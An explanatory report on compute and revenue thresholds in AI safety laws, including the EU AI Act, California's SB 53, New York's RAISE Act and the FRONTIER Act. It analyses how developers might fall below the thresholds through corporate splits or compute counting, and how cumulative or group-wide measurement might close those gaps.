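# Evading AI Regulatory Thresholds Through Shell Companies and Compute Reporting

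## Which AI laws use size thresholds, and how a firm could fall below them

An AI regulatory threshold determines which AI models or developers a law covers. A compute threshold applies to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations, and a financial threshold applies to companies whose revenue or spending exceeds a set sum. Lawmakers have used both to place heavier duties, such as publishing a safety plan, on the few developers at the frontier while sparing universities and small firms.

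A developer close to a size threshold has a reason to stay below it. It can lawfully do so by training a smaller model. But it might also divide its work, assets or budget among legally separate companies, or report less computation than it used. The law might then not cover the kind of model lawmakers meant to regulate.

### Measuring the computing behind a model

"Compute" can mean the hardware that runs AI or the amount of computation a task takes, and thresholds concern the amount. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. An article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, compares the total number of operations to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed, in FLOP per second, corresponds to the car's speed.

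For a language model, two numbers that developers often publish give a good estimate of the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or word fragments it trains on. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The computer first multiplies the parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations. It then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or four.

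Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is therefore 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or roughly 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This is nearly four times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and less than two fifths of the 10^26 threshold in American laws. The same model would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to cross the American threshold.

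A second method uses the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their top speed, and the share of that speed they achieved in practice. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision typical of training. If the chips reach 40% of that speed, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. If they reach 35%, the same chip-hours produce about 8.8 × 10^25 operations, which is below the 10^26 threshold. Two honest engineers could therefore place the same model on opposite sides of the threshold because they made slightly different assumptions.

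What to count as training compute is a larger source of disagreement than efficiency. *The role of compute thresholds* reports that no agreed standard exists for measuring it, and that most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from broad data. They leave out test runs and later refinement. The EU counts more than the final pre-training run, and what the total should include is disputed.

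Lawmakers accepted these uncertainties because the alternatives looked worse. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but not a model's abilities, and an outsider can in principle check the compute figure afterwards. The article still recommends compute only as a first filter that triggers closer scrutiny, because compute is an imperfect indicator of danger.

### The laws and their lines

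President Biden's Executive Order 14110 contained the first compute threshold in force anywhere, in October 2023. The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with a threshold, that same year, but the governor vetoed it. The legislature passed a lighter law, SB 53, in 2025. New York followed, and a federal bill appeared in July 2026.

| Rule | Line | Main duties above the line | Status in December 2026 |
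|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission; test the model; reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; keep the model secure | In force; these duties began to apply in August 2025 |
| Executive Order 14110 (US) | 10^26 operations | Report training plans, security measures and safety-test results to the federal government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
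| SB 1047 (California) | 10^26 operations and over $100 million in training cost | Safety plan; means of shutting the model down; yearly outside audit | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | 10^26 operations; further duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Report on each new model; report incidents within 15 days; for large developers, a published safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
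| RAISE Act (New York) | Same lines as SB 53 | Much the same, but incidents within 72 hours; for large developers, a statement of who owns them | Amended in March 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (US bill) | 10^26 operations; two higher tiers by revenue and AI spending | For the middle tier, a published framework and yearly audit; for the top tier, assessment by a licensed outside body | Not law; no floor vote |

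In the EU, a general-purpose model that crosses the 10^25 threshold is presumed to carry systemic risk, though its developer can try to rebut this. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities warrant it. A European developer that stays under 10^25 therefore has less certainty than an American one that stays under 10^26.

California and New York both combine a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. California's SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained, or begun training, a general model with more than 10^26 operations (text reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack). A "large frontier developer" is one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, differed more from California's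 law. An amendment the following March adopted California's thresholds and much of its wording, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Revenue affects a developer's exposure to fines as well as its duties. Every frontier developer in New York will have to publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only the large ones must write a safety framework, follow it, and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but the penalty clause names only large frontier developers. A firm that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations but kept its revenue under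 $500 million would still have some of the duties but would escape the main fines for neglecting them.

Other states may add their own thresholds. The Illinois legislature passed a similar bill, SB 315, in 2026. *A view from DC*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, identifies the bill's requirement for independent audits as the main difference from the California and New York laws.

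The FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would add a national rule alongside these. In the announcement from Rep. Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a supporter praises uniform standards in place of a "fifty-state patchwork". The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the 10^26 threshold and adds two tiers. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. For a very large frontier developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. A firm must meet both conditions, so a lab that spends heavily but has almost no sales would fall into neither tier. The bill would let the Commerce Department raise any of these thresholds by regulation, but not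 lower them. Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day, far above New York's.

The bill is unlikely to pass in its present form. LegiScan's tracking page, *US HB9925* (2026), records its introduction on 23 July and its referral to two House committees. In mid-September Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that there was no consensus on AI rules and that the president still opposed regulation. Two days later Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor. In the latest account, *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, on the website Paktechstan, Faisal (2026) reports that the chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee said in September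 that the bill would no longer advance, and that the sponsors have since released a revised outline. If the bill has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse, and a federal threshold would then need a new bill.

### Two ways below a line

A developer could fall below a threshold by splitting itself up, for example by placing its revenue in one company and its models in another, or by having several companies each pay for part of the computing. These could be shell companies or special purpose vehicles, which can look much alike on paper. A shell company is a legal entity with little business of its own, which can hold assets or sign contracts for someone else. A special purpose vehicle is a company set up for one project or asset, usually for ordinary financing reasons. Lenders to a new data centre, for instance, often want the building and its debts in a separate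 company so that trouble elsewhere in the group cannot affect them.

American laws address company splits mainly through the term "affiliate". In California and New York, an affiliate is a person that controls another person, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it, directly or through intermediaries. If a developer with $700 million in revenue split into companies earning $400 million and $300 million under one owner, the law would combine their revenues, so the split would achieve nothing. The FRONTIER Act's definition mentions only control "through an intermediary", so on a literal reading it could miss a parent that owns its subsidiary directly. This is presumably a drafting error.

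In all three texts, the affiliate rule applies to money but not to computing operations. The 10^26 test covers the computing that a person used, or intends to use, to train a model, including later modifications that "the developer" makes to an earlier model. None of these provisions mentions the developer's affiliates. It is therefore much less clear whether one company's training counts towards a sister company's total than whether its revenue does.

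The other way to fall below a threshold is to change the reported compute without changing the company. A developer might underreport its compute or, more plausibly, misclassify some training as research, testing, or routine use of a finished model. The efficiency it assumes can also change the total, as in the H100 example.

A firm can also combine the two methods. If a developer splits a large computing job among four companies, each using a different cloud provider, each provider sees only a modest job and none can contradict the developer's reported figure. Specialists call splitting or altering computing jobs for this purpose "compute structuring", by analogy with making many small bank deposits to stay under a reporting limit.

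### Avoidance, evasion and the ground between

Tax lawyers distinguish avoidance from evasion, and the same distinction applies to AI thresholds. Avoidance means lawfully arranging a firm's affairs so that the law, correctly applied to the true facts, does not cover it. A firm commits evasion when the law does cover it and it unlawfully hides or misstates the facts that would show this. For example, a developer that ends a training run at 9 × 10^25 operations to avoid the paperwork is practicing avoidance. A developer that uses 1.2 × 10^26 operations but reports 9 × 10^25 to the regulator is committing evasion, as is one that conceals its control of a company whose revenue should be counted with its own.

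These cases are hard to tell apart, partly because there is no agreed way to count training compute. A low figure may be a lie, a defensible reading of the statute or an honest mistake, and it is impossible to tell which from the figure alone.

The definition of control is also vague, because the state laws don't specify what percentage of shares amounts to it. An investor with a minority stake, a board seat and an exclusive contract to supply chips may have more influence over a laboratory than its nominal owners do. If the investor and the laboratory treat themselves as separate, they may not learn whether they are right until a court rules.

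Under the state laws, a person becomes a frontier developer by starting to train a model with the intention of using enough computing to cross the threshold. A team that planned a small run and extended it after good results has done nothing wrong until the plan changed, and outsiders will struggle to establish when that happened. Motive, however, often has no legal weight. A special purpose vehicle that exists for sound financial reasons and also happens to keep a group under a threshold is lawful, unless the statute has an anti-evasion clause, which lets an authority or court disregard an arrangement made to escape the law.

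Whether companies working together count as one developer may depend on the state. New York defines "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", so several companies that train one model by agreement might count as a single developer there even if no one controls them all. California's definitions for SB 53 contain no such phrase, so the same joint project could avoid California's law but violate New York's.

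There is no direct evidence that developers do any of this. No publicly documented case shows an AI developer using shell companies to escape an AI safety threshold, and no regulator is known to have penalised one for understating its training compute. The biggest firms may have little reason to evade the rules. The findings in New York's act state that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted and published safety frameworks, so falling below the threshold would save them little work.

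But the silence is weak evidence of good behaviour. The laws are new, and New York's has not yet taken effect. They also create few records that could reveal a false figure. New York will require a report with each new model that gives its release date, languages, intended uses and several other details, but not the amount of computing used to develop it. A developer that has decided it is below the threshold files nothing. Evidence of how firms behave when a technical rule blocks something they badly want has to come from neighbouring fields, above all the export controls on AI chips.

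People disagree about how to stop firms from evading the thresholds. Some would count all the compute used to train a model, whichever company supplied it and at whatever stage of training. Others would apply every size test to the whole corporate group, so that a firm could not fall below a threshold by using a new subsidiary or a friendly shell company. A third group would have developers and their compute suppliers report separately so that officials can compare the two reports. Sceptics argue that compute is too poor a guide to danger for so much law to depend on it, and that regulators should look at what a model can do or at the company that builds it.

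## The case for counting all the computing behind a model

Supporters of a cumulative count want to include the computing from every stage of a model's training, even if the model changes owners. They point out that each stage adjusts the parameters produced by the previous one, so a firm that takes over a partly trained model benefits from all the computing already used to train it. If a law counted only the second firm's share, it would treat a model that changed hands halfway through training more leniently than an identical model trained by a single company.

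Suppose Company A trains a general model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Company B then acquires a copy of the model's trained parameters, or weights, and continues the training with another 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The total is 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the 10^26 threshold in California and New York, but neither company has crossed it alone. This example assumes the companies are unrelated, because common ownership would raise separate questions. Whether Company B has to comply depends on which computing each law counts toward the threshold.

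### What the European Union counts

The EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold, in Article 51 of the AI Act, applies to the "cumulative" computation used to train a model. Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, gives three examples of what counts toward the total: pre-training, fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specially chosen set of data) and the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by an AI model).

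The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how to count the compute behind a model. Their general rule is that a developer should count all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The guidelines don't bind developers or courts, but the Commission intends to follow them when it enforces the AI Act.

For synthetic data, the count includes samples the developer discarded. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the computing behind all 100, because it needed all of them to find the best. It can leave out publicly available synthetic data, which may look no different from other public text.

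A developer that merges several models, for instance by averaging their weights, must add up the training compute of all of them, even though the averaging itself takes almost no computing. Two models trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each could therefore produce a merged model that counts as 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and exceeds the threshold. The Commission applies the same rule to a developer that starts training from existing weights, as Company B does.

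The Commission also lists computing that developers need not count, including safety testing, failed experiments that taught the staff something but left no trace in the model, and the training of reward models, which score the main model's answers while it learns. The most important exemption for evasion concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller student model to imitate a larger teacher model. The developer need not count the computing used to train the teacher, but must count the computing used to generate any private training data the teacher produces for the student.

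A single company cannot restart the count by releasing a new version under a new name. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its main pre-training run begins, including after release, as work on the same model. ("Provider" is the Act's term for the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.) Work that a contractor does on the provider's behalf also counts, so a developer cannot lower its total by hiring another firm to do half the training.

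An independent firm that modifies someone else's model faces a different test. It becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third as much compute as the original training took. The Commission chose a proportion rather than a fixed amount because training a large model on the same new data takes more compute than training a small one. It acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications met this test, and described the rule as mainly forward-looking. If the original model carried systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier takes on the full set of duties.

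This test leaves a small gap just above the threshold. If the original training took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and an independent firm adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total of 1.15 × 10^25 exceeds the threshold. But the firm has added only 28% of the original compute, so it does not become the provider, and the original provider has no obligation to count the other firm's work. One such modification cannot take the total past about 1.33 × 10^25, and the Commission can still designate a model if its capabilities raise concern. The Commission could close the gap by also treating a modifier as the provider whenever its work takes the cumulative total over 10^25.

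EU legislators amended the Act in 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the threshold as a cumulative 10^25 FLOP. That figure may change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. The counting rules also matter more than they did a year ago. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later.

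### Two readings of the California and New York laws

California and New York also count later training. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the computing total for a frontier model includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, guided by scores for each attempt) or other "material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The New York State Senate used the same words in the amended RAISE Act. A developer that stops a run at 9 × 10^25 operations and later adds 2 × 10^25 of fine-tuning has therefore crossed the threshold in both states.

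The wording is much less clear about Company B. On a broad reading, Company A's model is the "preceding foundation model", and nothing in the definition requires Company B to have trained it. Company B would then add the computing from Company A's original run to its own, reach 1.2 × 10^26 operations and become a frontier developer. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* fits this reading, since its summary of the New York rule leaves out the words "the developer applies". SB 53 also instructs courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes.

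A narrow reading relies on the definition of a frontier developer, which covers only a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to cross the threshold. Company B has used 6 × 10^25 operations and intends to use no more. On this reading, the finished model is a frontier model but has no frontier developer. Because the safety duties fall on developers, nobody would have to report on it.

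The broad reading could also make someone a frontier developer for a very small amount of training. Suppose Company A had trained a model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations and released the weights publicly. A student who fine-tuned it on one rented computer would have to count Company A's operations along with their own, and would become a frontier developer. The legislature is unlikely to have wanted that, since its findings mention sparing smaller companies behind the frontier. A court could avoid this result by holding that such a small change is not "material", but neither state sets a minimum.

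Although the broad reading better fits the law's purpose, the narrow one is closer to its definition of a developer. No court has ruled on the point yet, so a regulator would be unwise to assume that Company B is covered. Company A is probably not covered on either reading, because it used only 6 × 10^25 operations. New York's phrase about groups "acting in concert" might bring in both companies if they planned the work together, but not if Company B bought a finished model from a company it had no ties to.

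New York can probably settle the matter sooner than California. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), New York's regulators can make rules to implement their law, whereas California relies on recommendations to the legislature. California's Department of Technology must deliver its first recommendations on the definitions by 1 January 2027. The legislature told it to consider whether developers can work out in advance if the law covers them, and whether outsiders can check. To cover Company B but not the student, the department could recommend counting the computing behind an earlier model, whoever paid for it, once the new developer has added more than a set share.

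It is also unclear in both states whether the computing used to generate synthetic data counts. Neither law mentions synthetic data, but the definitions set out what the total "shall include", so other computing may count too. A developer that uses a lot of computing to generate private training data would have to count it in the EU but could plausibly leave it out in California.

### Fine-tuning and distillation in two earlier texts

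Both states had previously considered rules for models built from other models. California's vetoed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have set a separate threshold for fine-tuning. The bill applied to "covered models", those trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million worth of computing. A firm that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model and become its developer. Smaller changes would have produced a "derivative", and the original developer would have had to consider the risks from derivatives in its own safety tests.

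This line would have spared the student, but it applied only when the starting model was already covered. Company A's model, at 6 × 10^25, was not covered. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) conclude in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that fine-tuning would not have counted at all in such a case. One could argue otherwise, because the bill's main definition depended only on how much computing had gone into the model, and Company B's finished model had taken 1.2 × 10^26. But the bill defined a developer as someone who performs the "initial training" of a covered model or fine-tunes an existing covered model, and Company B did neither. However, SB 1047 extended to groups acting in concert, as New York's law does.

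The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the first version of the RAISE Act, treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too if training it cost more than $5 million. Pistillo and Villalobos put the cost of 10^26 operations at about $100 million, so $5 million would have bought roughly 5 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth of the ordinary threshold.

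The clause was narrower than it looks because the duties applied only to "large developers", those that had spent over $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. A laboratory that trained a huge teacher model and sold only small student models would have been covered, but an outside firm that spent $6 million distilling someone else's model would have made a frontier model without becoming a large developer.

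The first text also transferred a developer's duties to the buyer if the developer sold all its rights in a frontier model. New York dropped both this rule and the distillation clause when it rewrote the act in March 2026 to match California's. But under the rewritten act, large frontier developers must renew the disclosure statement they file with the state whenever ownership of a frontier model changes.

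The first text would probably have let Company B escape because of how it counted cost. It required more than $100 million of "compute cost" and counted only the final training run towards that sum. Company B's run would have cost about $60 million, so the model would have fallen below the cost threshold, although it would have exceeded the threshold for operations if Company A's share counted.

The table shows where each text leaves the two companies, assuming that both offer their models in the place concerned.

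| Text | Company A (6 × 10^25) | Company B (adds 6 × 10^25) |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and 2025 guidelines | Covered: six times the threshold | Covered: it adds 100% of A's total, and the limit is a third |
| SB 53 | Not covered | Covered on the broad reading (1.2 × 10^26); not on the narrow one (6 × 10^25) |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Not covered alone | The same two readings; A and B may be covered together if they acted in concert |
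| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Not covered | Probably not covered, because A's model was not a covered model; possibly covered if A and B acted in concert |
| RAISE Act, first text | Not covered | Probably not covered: its final run costs about $60 million; covered only if both stages count as one run |

The EU result is partly due to the EU's lower threshold, since each company's own share already exceeds 10^25. If each company had used a tenth as much computing, 6 × 10^24, Company A would be below the threshold. Company B would still be covered, because it would have added more than a third of Company A's amount and would have to count Company A's computing too, for a total of 1.2 × 10^25. So the EU rule does what supporters of cumulative counting want, at least for large modifications.

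### Techniques that save computing

Even a complete count of computing can understate a model's abilities if the developer has found a way to get the same abilities with less computing. Pistillo and Villalobos examined four techniques that might let a capable model stay below a threshold. They wrote before the Commission published its guidelines and while Executive Order 14110 was still in force.

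They proposed counting fine-tuning only once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether all at once or in stages. Company B, which adds 100%, would be well over this. They did not want to count all fine-tuning because it typically uses less than 1% of the computing that pre-training does, and tens of thousands of modified models are already in circulation.

The 15% comes from a 2022 study of how a language model's prediction error falls as its training compute grows. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that chance variation in the error is about 1%, so a researcher needs to see a fall of about 2% to be confident that a model has really improved. With the study's formula, this takes

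0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the computing, an increase of 14.4%, which they rounded up. The figure therefore marks the smallest improvement that a researcher could distinguish from noise. It has no direct connection to danger, or even to whether the model can do anything new. They also mention a fine-tuning method that greatly improved performance with only 0.1% to 1% of the original computing, which a 15% trigger would miss. The EU's one-third test is more lenient still, and the Commission's reasons for choosing a third rest on its expectations about large modifications and not on measurements.

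Model reuse, in which a trained model helps to teach a new one, saves much more computing. It includes distillation and two related methods from reinforcement learning. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that reuse can cut the computing needed by a factor of up to about ten. They suggested that a law could either cover every model taught by one above the threshold or lower the threshold tenfold for models made through reuse, to 10^25 in the United States and 10^24 in the EU.

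The evidence for "ten times" mixes quite different results. In one set of experiments, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less computing, a factor of two and a half. Another student model took 50 times less computing than its teacher. Some of the other examples compare the sizes of the two models, not the computing that went into them. Two of those are small versions of BERT, a language model from 2018. A student can also need less computing because it is less capable, in which case the saving is not a loophole.

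The first remedy avoids the problem of choosing a number. It would also deal with a case that particularly concerned the two researchers, in which a developer trains a teacher model above the threshold, never releases it, and sells only a student model below the threshold. California and New York partly cover this case already, because a person becomes a frontier developer by training a frontier model, whether or not it goes on sale. But the developer would owe no public report on the student, the model people use. The European Commission took the opposite approach to distillation when it let developers leave the teacher's training out of the count.

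In model expansion, a developer copies a small trained model into part of a larger one and then trains the larger one. Pistillo and Villalobos found reported savings of 20% to 76%, and suggested lowering the American threshold to 5 × 10^25 for expanded models, or to 2 × 10^25 to be cautious. The top figure comes from DeiT, a model that classifies images. The same method saved 39% for BERT and 60% for a small GPT model. None of these experiments used a model close to frontier size, so the percentages may not hold when the computing is many thousands of times greater. A cumulative rule solves part of this problem, since it adds the small model's training to the large one's.

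The remaining technique is to use more computing for inference, which means running the finished model. For example, a system might generate a thousand answers to a question and choose the best. The paper estimates that using 100 to 1,000 times more computing per request than usual can replace about a hundredfold increase in training computing. In mathematics and coding, a larger increase in inference can replace even more training. Pistillo and Villalobos would convert the extra inference into its training equivalent and add it to the total.

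This is the hardest of their proposals to put into a statute. Training compute is fixed when training ends, but whoever runs the model can change the inference compute with every request, so the statute would have to specify which setting counts. The exchange rate between training and inference compute is also uncertain, and the paper's worked example mistakenly describes an increase from 10^11 to 10^15 operations as a thousandfold, when it is ten thousandfold. The researchers do note that abuse is limited because heavy inference makes every use of the model more expensive.

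They acknowledge that their numbers are weak, because the experiments behind them were not designed to measure savings in computing. They also argue that lower thresholds would not burden regulators, because at the end of 2024 fewer than 20 organisations had trained a model above 10^25 FLOP and no known model had passed 10^26. Those counts are now two years old. The techniques are real, and there is good reason to treat a distilled or expanded model with suspicion. But a legislature that wrote "ten times" or "76%" into law would be guessing, and would do better to let a regulator set and revise the figures.

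### What Company B can know about Company A's total

A cumulative rule makes Company B's duties depend on how much compute another company used, perhaps years earlier. Company A may treat that figure as a trade secret or may have kept poor records. It seems unfair to penalise Company B for leaving out a number it never had, and firms could easily ignore a rule they cannot apply.

EU rules partly address this problem. Company A must keep technical documentation for the AI Office and give information to firms that build its model into their own products. But developers that release a model free of charge under an open-source licence are exempt from these duties unless the model carries systemic risk. The European Commission also foresaw that a provider might not pass on the compute figure.

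Company B can then estimate the computing Company A used. It has the weights, so it knows how many parameters the model has. If it can find out roughly how many tokens Company A used, it can count six operations per parameter per token. The European Commission accepts any method as long as the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30% and records its assumptions.

An error of that size would not matter in the example. If Company B estimates Company A's share at 6 × 10^25 and is off by up to 30% in either direction, the true figure is between 4.2 × 10^25 and 7.8 × 10^25. Adding Company B's own 6 × 10^25 gives a total between 1.02 × 10^26 and 1.38 × 10^26, which is still above the American threshold. Cases closer to the threshold would be harder to judge. If each company had used 5.2 × 10^25, the same error would put the total anywhere from 8.8 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26.

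If a modifier can neither learn nor estimate the original figure, the Commission replaces the one-third test with a fixed limit. If the original model carries systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Otherwise, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, where 10^23 is the level at which the Commission generally starts to treat a model as general-purpose. Company B's compute is far above both limits.

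The fixed limits are usually stricter than a limit calculated from Company A's actual total. Had Company B known that total, it could have added 2 × 10^25 FLOP before becoming a provider, six times the fixed limit. Company B therefore has a reason to ask for the figure before it buys the model. But the fixed limits determine only whether Company B is a provider. If Company A's model was below 10^25 FLOP, Company B still needs an estimate of its total to know whether the combined total has crossed the threshold.

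California and New York have no equivalent rules. Neither state requires Company A to tell a buyer how much computing it used, and neither provides a margin of error or a fixed limit for buyers who cannot find out. Company B would have to estimate the figure from whatever Company A has published, or insist on disclosure in the purchase contract.

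## The case for measuring the whole corporate group

A cumulative compute count depends on a model's history, which a company may need to get from another company. Supporters of group-wide measurement would instead place safety duties on any developer above a certain size, counting every business that it controls or that controls it. A firm could then move models, staff and contracts among its subsidiaries without changing its measured size.

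### Regulating the developer instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025) makes the fullest case for this approach. Dean Ball wrote it with Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, before Ball joined the White House's science and technology office.

Ball and Ramakrishnan begin with doubts about using compute as a trigger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that owed much of its skill to reinforcement learning and to longer "thinking" before each answer. The much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding, and it almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. Legislators also have to decide what counts as training, including whether repeated operations count twice when a run crashes and restarts from an earlier save, and whether the total keeps growing if a model keeps learning after its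 release. Two states could answer differently, and a developer near the threshold has a reason to pick whichever answer keeps it below. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a company's yearly spending to be easier for generalist lawmakers to follow, and to change more slowly than training methods do.

They also argue that some of the risk comes from the company rather than from any one model. A laboratory might guard a powerful algorithm so badly that a foreign state steals it. It might run dozens of small models together as a system as dangerous as one large model. Or it might have a capable agent that lacks knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that has it, and the combination could be more dangerous than either alone. A duty tied to a single model above a threshold could miss all of these risks. They compare AI developers to banks, whose failures can make a safe product risky overnight.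 By contrast, a drug maker's actions rarely make a drug more dangerous after it ships.

Their sample statute would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development for general AI models in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. They also suggest a trigger based only on compute spending, or one that combines the two kinds of spending. A hybrid law could cover the whole company's conduct once it trains one model above 10^26 operations. California and New York already come close to the hybrid, since the safety frameworks they require must cover internal governance as well as the models.

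Ball and Ramakrishnan anticipate the objection that a developer would split its research budget among several companies. They reply that courts have dealt with such tricks before. In veil piercing, a judge disregards the legal separation between a company and its owners. In substantive consolidation, a bankruptcy court pools the assets and debts of related companies. Labour law can treat nominally separate firms as one employer, and banking regulators have tests for common control. They put the number of American firms at the frontier at five to ten, so they expect any bad-faith split to be obvious.

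The small number of firms is the stronger part of this reply. Judges grant veil piercing and consolidation case by case, usually after someone has lost money, but a safety plan is most useful before a model comes out. The sample statute also covers only "an individual or entity" and has no affiliate rule, though the paper refers elsewhere to "closely related groups of entities". A developer that split $1.2 billion equally between two sister companies would fall outside the statute's literal terms until a court intervened.

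The draft federal *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) closes this loophole by adding up the spending of all affiliates and defining control. It also lowers the trigger to $1 billion over 36 months, about a third of the yearly rate in the Carnegie sample.

### How the affiliate rule works in California and New York

New York's amended RAISE Act (the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*) and California's SB 53 (in the text Counsel Stack reproduces) use the same definition of an affiliate. It covers parents, subsidiaries and sister companies. Because control can run "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries", adding layers of ownership doesn't change which companies are affiliates. If a founder owns a holding company that owns a shell company that owns a laboratory, the founder and both companies are affiliates of the laboratory. So is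 a cloud business that the founder owns separately.

The $500 million test counts the group's gross revenue from every line of business. A laboratory owned by a supermarket chain would have to include the chain's grocery sales.

Because the test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, a laboratory whose sales pass $500 million in February 2027 does not become large until January 2028. The statutes also don't say how to treat payments inside a group, which could matter to a firm near the threshold. Suppose one subsidiary sells $350 million of software to the public and pays a sister company $300 million for computing. The group's consolidated accounts would show only the $350 million earned from outsiders, but the two companies' gross revenues add up to $650 million. New York's regulators could settle this by rule.

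### Where the $500 million came from

In July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, agreed to add a revenue test to the bill, which had until then relied on compute. According to an analysis for the California Legislature that month, he did so because the governor's expert working group had concluded that compute thresholds work best as a first filter, and because he wanted to spare startups. The threshold was originally $100 million, a figure that came from Anthropic, which had recently used it when describing its own proposal for transparency rules.

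By September the figure had risen to $500 million. A second analysis for the California Legislature lists the increase among several changes to "address opposition concerns", along with removing independent audits and cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The increase looks like the result of bargaining rather than an estimate of where danger begins.

The same amendments also extended the law to smaller developers. Under the July version, a developer with less than $100 million in revenue would have had no duties. The September version created the lower tier, which requires every developer above 10^26 operations to publish a basic report and disclose serious incidents. It also dropped the requirement that developers with revenue between $100 million and $500 million publish a safety framework.

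New York's RAISE Act originally used a $100 million test for compute spending, while California used a revenue test (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Governor Hochul signed the bill on the condition that lawmakers agree to amend it (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). In her signing memorandum, she objected that it imposed duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

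City & State New York (2025) reported that Hochul opened negotiations with a nearly verbatim copy of SB 53. Legislators at first refused to accept the weaker text, then won some changes to strengthen it. The revenue test remained in the amendments she signed on 27 March 2026. The National Law Review attributed the test to her wish for "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". New York therefore seems to have switched to revenue more because it wanted a single standard than because it had found revenue to be a better guide to danger than spending.

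The two tests can give opposite results. A laboratory that had spent $150 million on computing for frontier models and earned $20 million would have been a large developer under New York's first text but would not be one under the amended text.

### What the FRONTIER Act adds up

The federal FRONTIER Act would require each developer to update its corporate group's 36-month revenue and spending totals every month. Averaged over the 36 months, the middle tier's thresholds are about $17 million in revenue and $333 million in spending a year, and the top tier's are about $1.7 billion and $3.3 billion.

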